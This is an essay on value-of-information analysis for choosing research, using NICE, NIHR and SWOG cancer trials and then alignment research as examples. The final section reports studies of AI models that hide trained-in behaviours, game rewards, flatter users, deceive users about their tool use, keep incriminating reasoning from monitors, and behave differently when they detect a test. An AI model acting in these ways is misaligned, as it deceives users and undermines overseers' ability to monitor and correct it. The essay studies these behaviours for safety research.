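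Costs that the health service can't recover are another reason to withhold approval. Claxton and colleagues point out that these include equipment and the initial costs of many treatments that improve health only later. In one version of Glynn's example, the initial costs outweighed the health gains for the first 14 years. If the service had approved the treatment and stopped using it after five years, it would have made a net loss, even if the treatment was good value in the long run. Claxton and colleagues say that in such cases an "only in research" decision, or even rejection, may be better than approval, whether or not the trial could still go ahead after approval.

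Sometimes lowering a drug's price is better than doing more research. If the manufacturer of the hypothetical drug cut its extra cost from £6,000 to £2,000, the drug would need to add only 0.08 QALYs to be cost-effective. That is less than even the pessimistic estimate of 0.1, so the service could approve it without a trial.

### Managed access and the Cancer Drugs Fund

Managed access is a form of approval with research for drugs that NICE isn't yet willing to recommend for routine use. The NHS pays for the drug from a separate fund for a limited time while evidence accumulates, and NICE then appraises it again. A committee can recommend this if the drug could plausibly be cost-effective at the offered price but the evidence is too uncertain. The committee must also expect that new evidence, from a trial or from NHS patients, could resolve the uncertainty within about five years and without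 too much work for hospitals.

The government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2011 to pay for cancer drugs that the NHS didn't otherwise provide. It overspent and produced little useful evidence. NHS England and NICE relaunched it in 2016 as a managed access scheme, and the Innovative Medicines Fund has offered managed access to drugs for other diseases since 2022.

Olaratumab, a drug for advanced soft tissue sarcoma, shows the Cancer Drugs Fund working as intended. In a trial of 133 patients, those who got olaratumab with standard chemotherapy lived nearly a year longer than those who got chemotherapy alone. NICE recommended the drug through the Fund in 2017. A trial of about 500 patients was already well under way, so the approval didn't put it at risk. In 2019 that trial showed no improvement in survival, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The NHS had paid for an ineffective drug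 for less than two years.

The multiple sclerosis drugs from the NICE pilot show the risk of relying on data from routine treatment. NICE turned the drugs down in 2002, but the Department of Health arranged for the NHS to provide them anyway. Doctors would monitor the patients, and the manufacturers would cut their prices if the drugs did worse than expected. Because all eligible patients could have the drugs, there was no randomised control group. Researchers had to compare the patients with records of untreated people from years earlier, and experts argued for years about whether the comparison was fair.

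Managed access follows much of the reasoning behind VOI, since a committee has to ask whether new evidence could change its decision and whether it will arrive in time. But committees usually answer these questions without calculating EVSI, so they may accept whatever data will be available without comparing its value to that of a better study.

### What NICE and NIHR require

NICE permits VOI but does not require it. NICE has a "reference case", a standard set of methods that analysts must use to make appraisals comparable. According to Claxton and colleagues' report on the NICE pilot, the 2004 version required probabilistic analysis but not VOI, which NICE's guide mentioned only as a possible source of information on research needs. NICE's 2022 manual for technology evaluations also leaves VOI out of the reference case.

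This makes it hard to accept Minelli and Baio's 2015 claim in *PLOS Medicine* that NICE had "promoted and used" VOI for over a decade. Their only source is Claxton and Sculpher's 2006 paper, which reports the two pilots and can't show what NICE did in the following nine years. "Promoted" is reasonable, since NICE's Decision Support Unit lists the NICE pilot among its own reports, but "used" is true only of the pilot and individual analyses, not of appraisals in general. Minelli and Baio themselves say uptake has been "much more limited" among organisations that commission research.

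NIHR has shown interest in VOI without making it routine. It helped fund Glynn's research and gave him six past proposals, chosen for their variety. His basic rapid method directly suited only two of them, and he had to extend it for the other four, which included a feasibility study and a proposal to stop giving patients a very expensive drug. The applicants for the shoulder trial included a VOI analysis in their bid, so NIHR will accept one. But in 2024 Glynn and colleagues were still urging funders to expect applicants to provide the necessary inputs, which suggests that NIHR did not yet require them.

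Glynn says decision-makers don't use VOI because they are unfamiliar with it, and stay unfamiliar because they don't use it. He partly blames academics for putting more effort into technical extensions than into explaining the basic idea.

Researchers use VOI to argue for their next study. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* (2025) considers a follow-on trial of allergy assessment for people whose records say they are allergic to penicillin. The trial would need 1,267 more participants, according to a conventional power calculation, and would cost £2.37 million over 46 months. Its ENBS would be £17.2 million if it measured only clinical outcomes, and £241.5 million if it also measured costs and quality of life. Changing the sample size to the optimum of 840 would add only another £0.2 million.

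### How NIHR chooses topics instead

The HTA programme funds research in two ways. In the researcher-led stream, applicants propose their own questions. In the commissioned stream, the programme chooses the questions and invites researchers to bid for the work. Suggestions for these questions come from doctors, managers, patients, professional bodies and published reviews, and panels decide which to take forward.

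*Research to meet the needs of the NHS* looked at 112 trials that the programme had funded and published by March 2011. Of these, 77 began with suggestions from a broad consultation of NHS staff, patients and professional groups, and 25 came from systematic reviews. The programme had classed 58 out of 84 as "must commission", meaning that it would keep trying if the first advertisement didn't lead to a funded study. These figures show that the programme listened to the people who would use the results, but not whether the trials were more valuable than the ones it turned down.

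The James Lind Alliance, another source of questions, brings patients, carers and clinicians together in "priority setting partnerships", each covering one condition or area of care. A partnership collects questions through a survey and checks which of them research has already answered. The participants then narrow the list in stages and usually agree on a top 10 at a final workshop. Funders can use the final list when deciding what to commission, and applicants often cite it to show that their question matters to patients.

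A place in the top 10 is good evidence that people care about a question, but little evidence that an answer would change treatment. Patients may reasonably want to know which of two treatments is better, even when the likely difference is too small to justify a trial. VOI, however, can value only the options and outcomes in the model, which may omit what matters most to patients. In the shoulder trial, for example, patients might have cared more about sleeping through the night than about their score at 12 weeks. Minelli and Baio suggest building patients' preferences into the VOI model. A funder could also use a partnership to choose the questions and then a rapid VOI analysis to find which are worth the cost of a study.

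## Tests with funders in the United States and other countries

Neither British pilot recorded what the committees would have decided without VOI. An American experiment came closer to showing this. SWOG, a cancer trial network funded by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), let researchers estimate the value of nine proposed trials, and its executive committee scored each proposal before and after seeing the VOI estimates.

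### Nine cancer trials, scored twice

At SWOG, specialists in one type of cancer develop a proposal and present it to the executive committee. Committee members score it from 1 (best) to 5, based on its scientific strength, feasibility, overlap with other trials and likely effect on patients. Proposals with good scores go to NCI, which makes the final funding decision. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) added VOI to this process between February 2015 and December 2016, and describe the results in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*.

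For each proposal, the researchers built a Markov model with up to three health states: alive before the trial's primary outcome (such as the cancer returning), alive after it, and dead. They calculated the EVSI for the trial's planned size and length, using a 10-year time horizon and valuing a QALY at $150,000.

| Proposed trial | New patients a year | Score before | Score after | Value per patient | Value for all patients |
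|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary, 600 people | 15,400 | 4.00 | 4.00 | $292,360 | $16.4bn |
| Breast, 276 people | 4,000 | 2.75 | 2.88 | $157,673 | $2.4bn |
| Bladder, 616 people | 25,900 | 2.75 | 2.50 | $28,422 | $2.4bn |
| Pancreatic, 132 people | 10,000 | 2.50 | 2.83 | $13,033 | $0.73bn |
| Breast, 60 people | 1,000 | 2.88 | 3.38 | −$6,502 | −$0.03bn |
| Breast, 1,000 people | 1,200 | 2.50 | 2.56 | −$28,497 | −$0.07bn |
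| Gastric, 219 people | 4,000 | 2.50 | 3.40 | −$70,840 | −$1.1bn |
| Colorectal, 86 people | 3,000 | 2.22 | 2.50 | −$66,106 | −$1.1bn |
| Colorectal, 102 people | 26,540 | 3.00 | 4.00 | −$14,654 | −$2.1bn |

Eight of the nine scores changed, seven of them for the worse, but the committee didn't reverse any decision to approve or reject a proposal.

Carlson and colleagues report that the rankings before and after differed significantly (P = 0.03). But they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which detects whether scores moved consistently in one direction. Running it on the published scores gives about the same P value, so the result shows mainly that the scores got worse. If every score had worsened by half a point, the P value would have been even smaller, but the ranking would not have changed.

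The order changed somewhat. If SWOG had used the first set of scores to choose only four of the trials, it would have picked the smaller colorectal trial, the gastric trial, the pancreatic trial and the largest breast trial. With the second set, it would have picked the bladder trial instead of the gastric trial, a change that the estimates support.

It is hard to tell whether members were responding to the estimates. Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 points for the five proposals with negative estimates, and by only 0.05 for the four with positive ones. But a rank test shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. Carlson and colleagues found no significant association between the estimates and the changes in score, but nine proposals are too few to rule out an association. They had no comparison group that scored the proposals twice without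 seeing estimates, so members may have become more critical just because they were scoring a second time. Because voting was anonymous, the researchers couldn't track how each member's scores changed.

The proposal with the highest estimate was for cancer of unknown primary, cancer that has spread from a site doctors can't find. It had the worst score, and the committee left that score unchanged. The committee may have been right to ignore the estimate, which was $292,360 per patient. At $150,000 per QALY, that equals nearly two years of full health for every patient, averaged over all the results the trial might produce, including those that would change nothing. Many people with this cancer live for less than a year, so one trial is unlikely to be worth that much.

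### How an estimate can be negative

In standard VOI, information can't have a negative value before subtracting its cost, because a decision-maker can always ignore it. The trials' costs are too small to explain SWOG's negative figures. At $10,000 per participant, the larger colorectal trial would cost about $1 million, compared with the $2.1 billion loss.

Bennette developed the value of information method with SWOG members in *Prioritizing research* (2015). Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues published a later version in *Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses* (2016). Most SWOG members thought treatment decisions should depend on health benefits alone, and American doctors often decide that way. Bennette's simulation therefore has doctors adopt a new treatment if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that it works better, whatever it costs.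 The analyst adds up the costs afterwards.

Suppose a new drug costs $90,000 more per patient than the old one. It has a 60 per cent chance of adding 0.4 QALYs per patient and a 40 per cent chance of taking away 0.4. Doctors keep using the old drug because 60 per cent is below the 80 per cent requirement. If a perfect trial finds that the new drug works, they switch, and each patient gains health worth $60,000 at an extra cost of $90,000. The trial therefore has a 60 per cent chance of causing a $30,000 loss per patient, which gives it a value of −$18,000 per patient.

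If doctors considered the cost, they would keep the old drug whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth zero. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001), in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, argue that treatment choices should be based on expected utility, and under that rule a trial's value can't fall below zero. But a negative estimate may still be a good prediction, because if doctors will prescribe an overpriced drug once a trial shows it works, the trial will lead to a worse use of money.

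The 80 per cent requirement also makes trials look more valuable. On health alone, the invented drug is already the better choice, with an expected gain of 0.08 QALYs. Standard VOI assumes that doctors adopt it now, so a perfect trial is worth 0.16 QALYs because it would let them avoid the drug if it is harmful. Under the SWOG rule, doctors wait for the trial, so it is worth 0.24 QALYs. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher would count the extra 0.08 as the value of implementation.

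### The investigators' objections

Investigators complained that the analysis unfairly penalised them for high drug prices, which they didn't control and which would change over time. According to Bennette, a slight majority of SWOG members thought SWOG should run the trials that could improve health most, regardless of cost. A slightly smaller group called ignoring costs "naïve and shortsighted". Others pointed out that some treatments for early cancer would save money later by preventing it from progressing.

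The researchers responded by reporting a second, "clinical" estimate that left out treatment costs. In Bennette's earlier test of the method on proposals that SWOG reviewed between 2008 and 2013, all eight that she could value had a positive value on health alone, but five became negative when she included costs. The value of a trial of a new prostate cancer drug fell from $1.0 billion to −$4.2 billion. In the later experiment, the clinical estimates were positive for all nine proposals.

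The investigators' concern about prices was reasonable. An analyst may have to guess the price of a drug that isn't yet on the market, and *Value of Information Choices that Influence Estimates* (Koffijberg, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) lists future price changes among the things that can alter a VOI result. But leaving out the cost is the same as assuming the drug is free. The researchers could instead have reported the price at which each trial's value becomes negative, which is $60,000 for the invented drug.

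Investigators who studied rare cancers objected that the population estimates put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers added a value per patient. On that measure, the breast cancer trial of 276 people was worth more than five times as much as the bladder trial, although both were worth $2.4 billion in total. A value per patient is a poor guide to which trial to fund, because the cost of a trial doesn't fall in proportion to the number of people with the disease. SWOG had a better reason to favour rare cancers, since it sees part of its job as running trials that drug companies and single hospitals are less likely to run. An analyst could allow for this by reducing the value of any trial that somebody else would probably run.

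Setting the prior was the hardest problem. None of the earlier proposals in Bennette's sample cited a previous study of the same treatments in the same kind of patient, and SWOG's experts struggled to say how uncertain they were about a new treatment's effect. The researchers surveyed them on how likely the trial was to achieve its planned result. To reduce optimism, they sent the survey to the whole disease committee, including people who hadn't worked on the proposal, and told respondents how often past trials had succeeded.

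For the earlier proposals, Bennette used the historical record directly. In NCI-sponsored trials from 1955 to 2006, the new treatment did at least slightly better about 60 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of trials found a statistically significant benefit. She chose each prior so that the new treatment had a 60 per cent chance of being better and a 25 per cent chance of doing at least as well as the trial's designers hoped. With HR for the hazard ratio:

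P(HR < 1) = 0.60

P(HR ≤ target) = 0.25

If the target is 0.75 and the prior is normal on the log scale, these conditions give a central hazard ratio of 0.92 and a 95 per cent range of 0.50 to 1.70. Glynn and colleagues' later prior for cancer trials has the same central ratio but a narrower range.

This approach's weakness is that the prior depends on the designers' target. If they hoped for a hazard ratio of 0.50, the range would be 0.19 to 3.58. An implausibly large target effect widens the prior, which usually makes the trial look more valuable. This problem especially affects small trials, because a power calculation justifies a small sample only if the target effect is large.

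The expert survey didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers later revalued a breast cancer proposal, its EVSI was $118,300 per patient with the historical data and $348,300 with the survey. A committee can't put much trust in a ranking of proposals when the choice between two reasonable priors can nearly triple a trial's estimated value.

### Choosing several trials at once

Bennette also studied the risk that a trial recruits too few patients to answer its question. Of 787 NCI-sponsored cancer trials that started between 2000 and 2011, 145 (18 per cent) closed with fewer than half the planned patients or were recruiting at less than half the planned rate. She built a statistical model to predict which trials would have this problem. Recruitment was worse when more trials were competing for the same patients or when a trial needed a larger share of the eligible patients.

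The modelled chance of recruiting at least half the planned patients ranged from 72 to 98 per cent across SWOG's past proposals. Bennette multiplied each trial's value by this probability and looked for the combination of trials with the highest total. Counting health alone, the five trials that SWOG had approved were worth $11.3 billion. The best alternative set had six trials, was worth $26.3 billion and needed about 200 fewer patients.

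This is a sensible way to use the estimates, but the gain isn't evidence that the estimates are right. Bennette used the same figures to choose the alternative set and to value it, so that set was bound to look at least as good as SWOG's choice. If a prior made one trial look too valuable, the calculation would tend to select that trial.

### An earlier exercise in cancer genomics

VOI had more influence on rankings in CANCERGEN, an earlier project with SWOG on genetic and other laboratory tests for cancer patients. *Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process*, by Carlson, Thariani and colleagues, describes their work with 13 advisers, including patient advocates, insurers, test developers and oncologists. The group had already narrowed a long list of tests to three without using VOI. It then ranked the three before and after seeing an EVPI for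 each.

| Test | Purpose | EVPI | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCC1 | Guiding chemotherapy after surgery for early lung cancer | $2.2bn and $2.8bn for two stages of disease | 1 | 1 |
| EGFR | Selecting patients with advanced lung cancer for a maintenance drug | $33m | 2 | 3 |
| Breast tumour markers | Detecting a recurrence of breast cancer | $2.1bn | 3 | 2 |

The breast cancer figure of $2.1 billion is the product of three numbers. On the existing evidence, the decision about whether to use the markers had a 43 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong decision cost $11,700 per patient on average, and about 417,000 patients would face the decision over 10 years. For EGFR, the chance of being wrong was only 11 per cent and the average cost of an error was $1,600.

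Some advisers had thought of the breast markers as an old technology that doctors used inappropriately, and hadn't realised how much a study of them could be worth. A study could show that the health system is wasting money on the markers, or that they could benefit a large number of women. Seven of the 13 said the results had changed their rankings, nine found VOI useful, and all said they would use it again.

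This is the clearest case in which VOI appears to have changed people's priorities. The difference between $33 million and $2.1 billion was large enough that considerable errors in the models would not have erased it. But the advisers only made recommendations to SWOG, and the exercise had no control group. It was also slow, taking seven researchers seven months at about 40 per cent of full time each, and it cost about $250,000. Several advisers said EVSI would be more useful for judging particular studies.

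### Pilots by public agencies

Two American public bodies that support research on treatments have also tried VOI. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) paid for the minimal modelling report by Meltzer and colleagues, and *Evaluating the Potential Use of Modeling and Value-of-Information Analysis* describes a test of VOI in AHRQ's programme of evidence reviews. *Systematizing the Use of Value of Information Analysis in Prioritizing Systematic Reviews* extends VOI to choosing which reviews to carry out. AHRQ can't pay for every review, even though reviews cost much less than trials.

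Carlson and colleagues compare CANCERGEN with an AHRQ-funded project in which participants ranked research questions within a single topic and saw EVPI expressed per person. The participants were receptive to VOI, but the researchers concluded that it was feasible only with enough time, money and expertise. Carlson and colleagues do not mention any funding decision that changed.

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) paid for the SWOG experiment and produced teaching material, including *Value of Information Analysis for Patient Centered Outcomes Research Prioritization*, which calculates an EVPI from ten simulation runs. In its summary of the SWOG results, PCORI says research funders "may consider" the quicker method, but it does not commit to using the method itself.

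In Australia, a national centre for nursing research in Queensland used VOI to assess its own research on protecting hospital patients' skin. Its team used the analysis to decide which interventions to adopt, how to design further trials and which trials to run first. Researchers who assess their own work can act on the results without persuading a separate committee. But they also choose the inputs, so a funder would want somebody else to check them.

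Koffijberg and colleagues report that the revised Dutch guidelines for economic evaluations of drugs include VOI, which gives it a firmer official place in the Netherlands than it has at NICE. The guidelines concern evaluations of treatments, so they can make VOI estimates more available, but they don't require research funders to act on them.

Researchers who study how to run trials have adopted a simpler version of VOI analysis. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* adds a VOI criterion for deciding whether to test a recruitment method again. Under this criterion, more research is worthwhile if it could bring in at least 4.71 extra participants per 1,000. That figure is the median for the recruitment methods considered, so about half of them pass whether or not the research is worth its cost.

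### Why funders rarely use it

Academic interest in VOI has grown much faster than its use by funders. Koffijberg and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2017 and found 174 papers that applied VOI to a health question without focusing on methodology. But *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization*, a 2020 commentary on the ISPOR reports, says research funders don't routinely use quantitative methods of this kind.

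The SWOG committee had the VOI results in time and still made the same decisions, so calculation time, the most obvious explanation, does not seem to be the reason. ICPSR, an archive that holds data from the SWOG study, describes calculation time as a limit on the use of VOI by reviewers with tight deadlines, but SWOG largely solved this problem. Once the method was ready, one researcher needed four or five hours per proposal, and each estimate was available within about a week.

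Carlson and colleagues conclude that the barriers are mainly cultural, and cite earlier research in support. Some SWOG members did resist, and a few took no part in the training or evaluation. But of the 12 members who answered the final survey, 42 per cent supported adding VOI to the review process, 41 per cent were neutral and 17 per cent were opposed. Two-thirds rated their knowledge of VOI as moderate or high by the end, compared with none at the start.

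The nine members who answered both surveys also gave more weight to economic value after the experiment, with its average importance rising from 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared 11 factors, so one such change could be due to chance, but the ratings suggest that members didn't reject the idea outright.

"Culture" also covers disagreements that more training wouldn't remove. A doctor may understand VOI but reject its objective because they think SWOG should seek the largest health gain whatever the drug costs. Minelli and Baio complain that funders show little recognition of the need to assess whether research is good value for money. Many SWOG members recognised the question but disagreed about whether they should be the ones to answer it.

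Distrust of the models is a better explanation than it may first appear. According to Carlson and colleagues, members of the British committees questioned the models' quality and relevance, and SWOG's members had similar reasons to doubt its figures. At Bennette's assumed cost of $10,000 per participant, the four positive estimates were about 390 to 2,700 times the cost of the trial. Real costs may be much higher, but even the lowest positive estimate is nearly six times the roughly $124 million that SWOG says it spends on a trial that leads to the approval of a new cancer drug. When every positive estimate is so far above the cost, the figures can help a committee rank those trials but not decide which are worth funding at all, and that ranking depends on priors that the experts found hard to state.

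A record of successful predictions would give committees more reason to trust the estimates. The SWOG experiment couldn't provide one because it ended with the committee's scores. SWOG has also reviewed 182 NCI-sponsored phase III trials that enrolled patients between 1980 and 2017, and found that 82 influenced practice. Of those, 35 had negative results, which supports the view that a trial can be valuable even if the new treatment fails. But the review can't show whether VOI would have identified the influential trials in advance.

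Authority matters as well. Carlson and colleagues suggest testing VOI at NCI, where the people who see the estimates would also control the money.

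## Looking for the same inputs in alignment research

An AI company that tests its own model can act on the result directly, so alignment research doesn't always face SWOG's problem of authority. The inputs are a bigger problem. The table lists the health inputs beside their closest counterparts in alignment research.

| Health input | Closest counterpart in alignment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption decision | Releasing a model, choosing a safeguard, renewing a grant | Available at some developers, obtainable elsewhere |
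| Primary outcome | Detection rates, misbehaviour rates, benchmark scores | Available |
| QALY and threshold | None | Missing |
| Baseline rate | Misbehaviour per 100,000 responses | Available to developers, partly obtainable by others |
| Patients per year | Conversations or models affected | Obtainable |
| Minimum worthwhile difference | Improvement that justifies a safeguard's cost | Obtainable for a single decision |
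| Study cost and duration | Proposal budget and timetable | Available |
| Prior | Results of earlier projects | Obtainable for some tools, missing for whole agendas |
| Trial effect compared with effect in ordinary use | Transfer from test models to frontier systems | Obtainable for common behaviour, missing for rare or hidden behaviour |
| Time horizon | Time until new models make a finding obsolete | Obtainable |
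| Discount rate | The same | Available |

### Who would act differently

A VOI calculation starts with a choice between named options. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The company's options are to let its staff use the model, restrict it, or hold it back. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, at "significant compute cost". A study of what the monitoring catches could help the company decide whether to continue it.

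The analyst also needs to know which result would change the choice, which Woods and colleagues call the trigger value. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that their forecasts of misbehaviour can inform OpenAI's decision to release a model. Suppose OpenAI would delay a release if a model deceived users about its use of tools in more than 50 of every 100,000 responses (an invented trigger). An analyst could then estimate how likely a forecast was to change the decision. If OpenAI would release the model at any plausible rate of deception, even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing for that decision.

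A foundation that supports an interpretability agenda could also decide, before it pays for a test, what result would make it move the money elsewhere. A regulator could use a result to require a safeguard or delay a release, but only if the law gives it that power. Without that power, it is in the same position as NICE's research committee, which could only promote research questions to funders.

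One finding can inform several decision-makers. When a health study is relevant to several countries, Woods and colleagues repeat the calculation for each country and add up the results. An analyst could do the same for each company that might use an auditing tool, allowing for those that already have something better.

### Many outcomes and no common unit

Alignment researchers have plenty of outcomes to measure. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviours in AI models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, each to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. Some flattered users, for example, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

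At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best of 12 additional tools. That tool uses a second AI model to write many texts for the model under test to continue, outside the usual chat format.

This is a clear primary outcome, but the average gives every behaviour the same weight. Another tool gives the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program. With Petri, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But it identified a tendency to withhold information from people who might harm animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. The totals for these two behaviours are 78 for Petri and 77 for ordinary chat. If missing the deference were twice as serious, the weighted totals would be 119 and 94. Choosing between the tools therefore requires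 a judgement about how bad each behaviour is.

Comparing whole models raises the same difficulty. According to OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old model misbehaved 100 times and monitors missed 20 per cent of those incidents, while the new model misbehaved 50 times and monitors missed 50 per cent. The new model would misbehave half as often, but 25 of its incidents would go unnoticed, compared with 20 of the old model's.

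A single treatment can also improve one outcome and worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods for making models behave more consistently, using models that researchers had first trained to misbehave. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) in 80 per cent of runs. But every method made sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

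Health researchers could create the QALY because illness and death are common enough to measure. Many alignment funders worry most about a catastrophe caused by a misaligned system, but they have no past cases to estimate how often a given test result is followed by one. An audit averts harm only if the model has a dangerous flaw, the audit finds it, the developer responds, and the flaw would otherwise have done damage. The audit's detection rate measures only the second of these conditions. Clinical trials often measure intermediate outcomes too, but earlier studies usually give analysts some way to convert them into QALYs.

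Another reason is that nobody allocates all the money for alignment research or has the authority to impose a unit on the field. NICE needs a common unit because it compares treatments for different diseases, and it can make companies use one. Alignment funders would find it difficult to agree on a unit anyway, because one who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent would convert the same detection rate into very different amounts of harm.

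A single decision may not need the common unit. A developer choosing between two auditing tools could decide that the more expensive one is worth its price only if it finds at least 5 more flaws per 100. The developer can set this minimum worthwhile difference without converting flaws into anything else. But a funder choosing between auditing and removing dangerous material from training data, for example, would need the common unit, because the two agendas have different outcomes.

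### Rates, scale and cost

The baseline rate is how often a model misbehaves under current safeguards, and developers can measure it from their own records. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and used AI graders to label 20 kinds of misbehaviour. "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, had a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. Outsiders don't have these records. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from public collections of chats were weaker but still informative.

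The number of conversations is the obvious replacement for the number of patients, and it works well for everyday misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user about what a tool did. For a rare and serious flaw, the number of models may matter more, because every copy of a model has the same flaw and a single decision to release the model exposes everyone.

Study costs are at least as easy to find as in medicine, and experiments can be much faster because there are no patients to recruit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 setups, or about 11,600 times in all. An EVSI calculation that treated every run as an independent patient would greatly overstate how much we could learn from the study. Repeating a run shows how reliably the agent finds one flaw in one model, but the evidence about how well it would find other flaws comes from only 14 behaviours.

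### The record of past projects

Glynn and colleagues could base their cancer prior on a complete series of past trials. The nearest equivalent in alignment is Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety, now in its third edition. It organises about 800 links by agenda, explains how many of the agendas are supposed to reduce risk, and tracks things that "didn't pan out". The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They acknowledge that the review mostly captures work on problems that are clear enough to write papers about.

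This helps a funder find out who is working on what and who disagrees with them. To calculate a success rate, a funder would also need a list of every project started, a definition of success, and each project's result.

Relying on well-known results could make a prior too optimistic about what further work will find. In 2025, for example, researchers reported "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow harmful task makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a later replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. The effect was concentrated in the largest models, so it may still matter for the most capable AI systems. The paper also cites a study in which all four versions of a model, each with different pretraining data,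 showed the effect, so a prior should allow for both results.

For some narrow questions, a rough prior is already possible. Of the 12 tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, three beat ordinary chat by at least 16 percentage points and at least five did worse than ordinary chat. A funder considering a new auditing tool could start from this record instead of from what the tool's inventors hope it will do. Twelve tools tested by one team is not much evidence, but Glynn and colleagues based their prior for injuries on only six comparisons.

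Whole research agendas have no comparable record, and surveys and scoring exercises are the usual substitutes. A funder could start such a record by listing every grant it made several years ago, including those that produced nothing, and asking outsiders whether each project did what its proposal promised. Checking old grants is slow, but the results would be useful in every later funding round.

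### Whether test results transfer

The "data gap" between trials and ordinary use is probably wider in alignment than in medicine. Researchers can't wait for a frontier model to develop a dangerous hidden flaw, so they train flaws into test models, which they call "model organisms". Nobody knows how well a tool that finds these planted flaws would find flaws that arose by accident.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success depended heavily on how they had made the test models. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then used one of two methods to train the models not to admit it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest combination and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The best tool raised the overall success rate by 22.5 percentage points, but on the hardest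 models no tool added more than 2.1, and nine of the 12 did worse than ordinary chat. They say they don't know which combination best represents future frontier models, so a developer who chose the tool with the best average result could gain almost nothing from it.

Training can also damage a test model in ways unrelated to its planted flaw. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a secret rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

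Wang and colleagues then retrained each model by a different method and tried nine interpretability tools on it. One of them, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Its ability to reveal the secret rule improved most in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. In another team's collection of 19 test models, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

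A damaged test model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. A test model can also make a tool look better than it is, because training sometimes leaves obvious traces in the model's internal activity that a realistic flaw might not. These results are correlations in models with one or two billion parameters, so they don't show how large either error would be for a frontier model.

Using a real frontier model avoids these problems, but the model may detect that it's being tested and respond differently. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that one sentence announcing an alignment test changed judgements about war in models from 13 developer families. For nine models, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the main factor. Most tests are less explicit, and the paper recommends studying subtler cues.

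Subtler cues may be enough, however. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, the classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. A decision-maker counting on that assessment would have learned little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

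Some developers now check for this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model says it's being tested in safety evaluations with how often it says so in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt. The similar rates are reassuring, but a model can distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

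The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses records of its staff working with a coding assistant as a comparison. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If a task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, a test with that task can still fairly represent how the model behaves.

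Even an accurate result for a model may not hold for the product people use. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), adding the same scaffold (the instructions and software around a model) raised one score to its maximum for one model but didn't change it for another.

### A direct test of prediction

Williams and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on transfer, because they compared predictions with the model's behaviour after release. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next response. They counted the misbehaviour in these responses, then measured it again in real conversations after release.

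The researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's standard test on difficult prompts for some categories of misbehaviour. In those categories, when the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time and the standard test 54 per cent, little better than chance. The standard test may still be good at finding the worst things a model can do, but it is not reliable enough for a release decision that depends on whether a problem is becoming more common.

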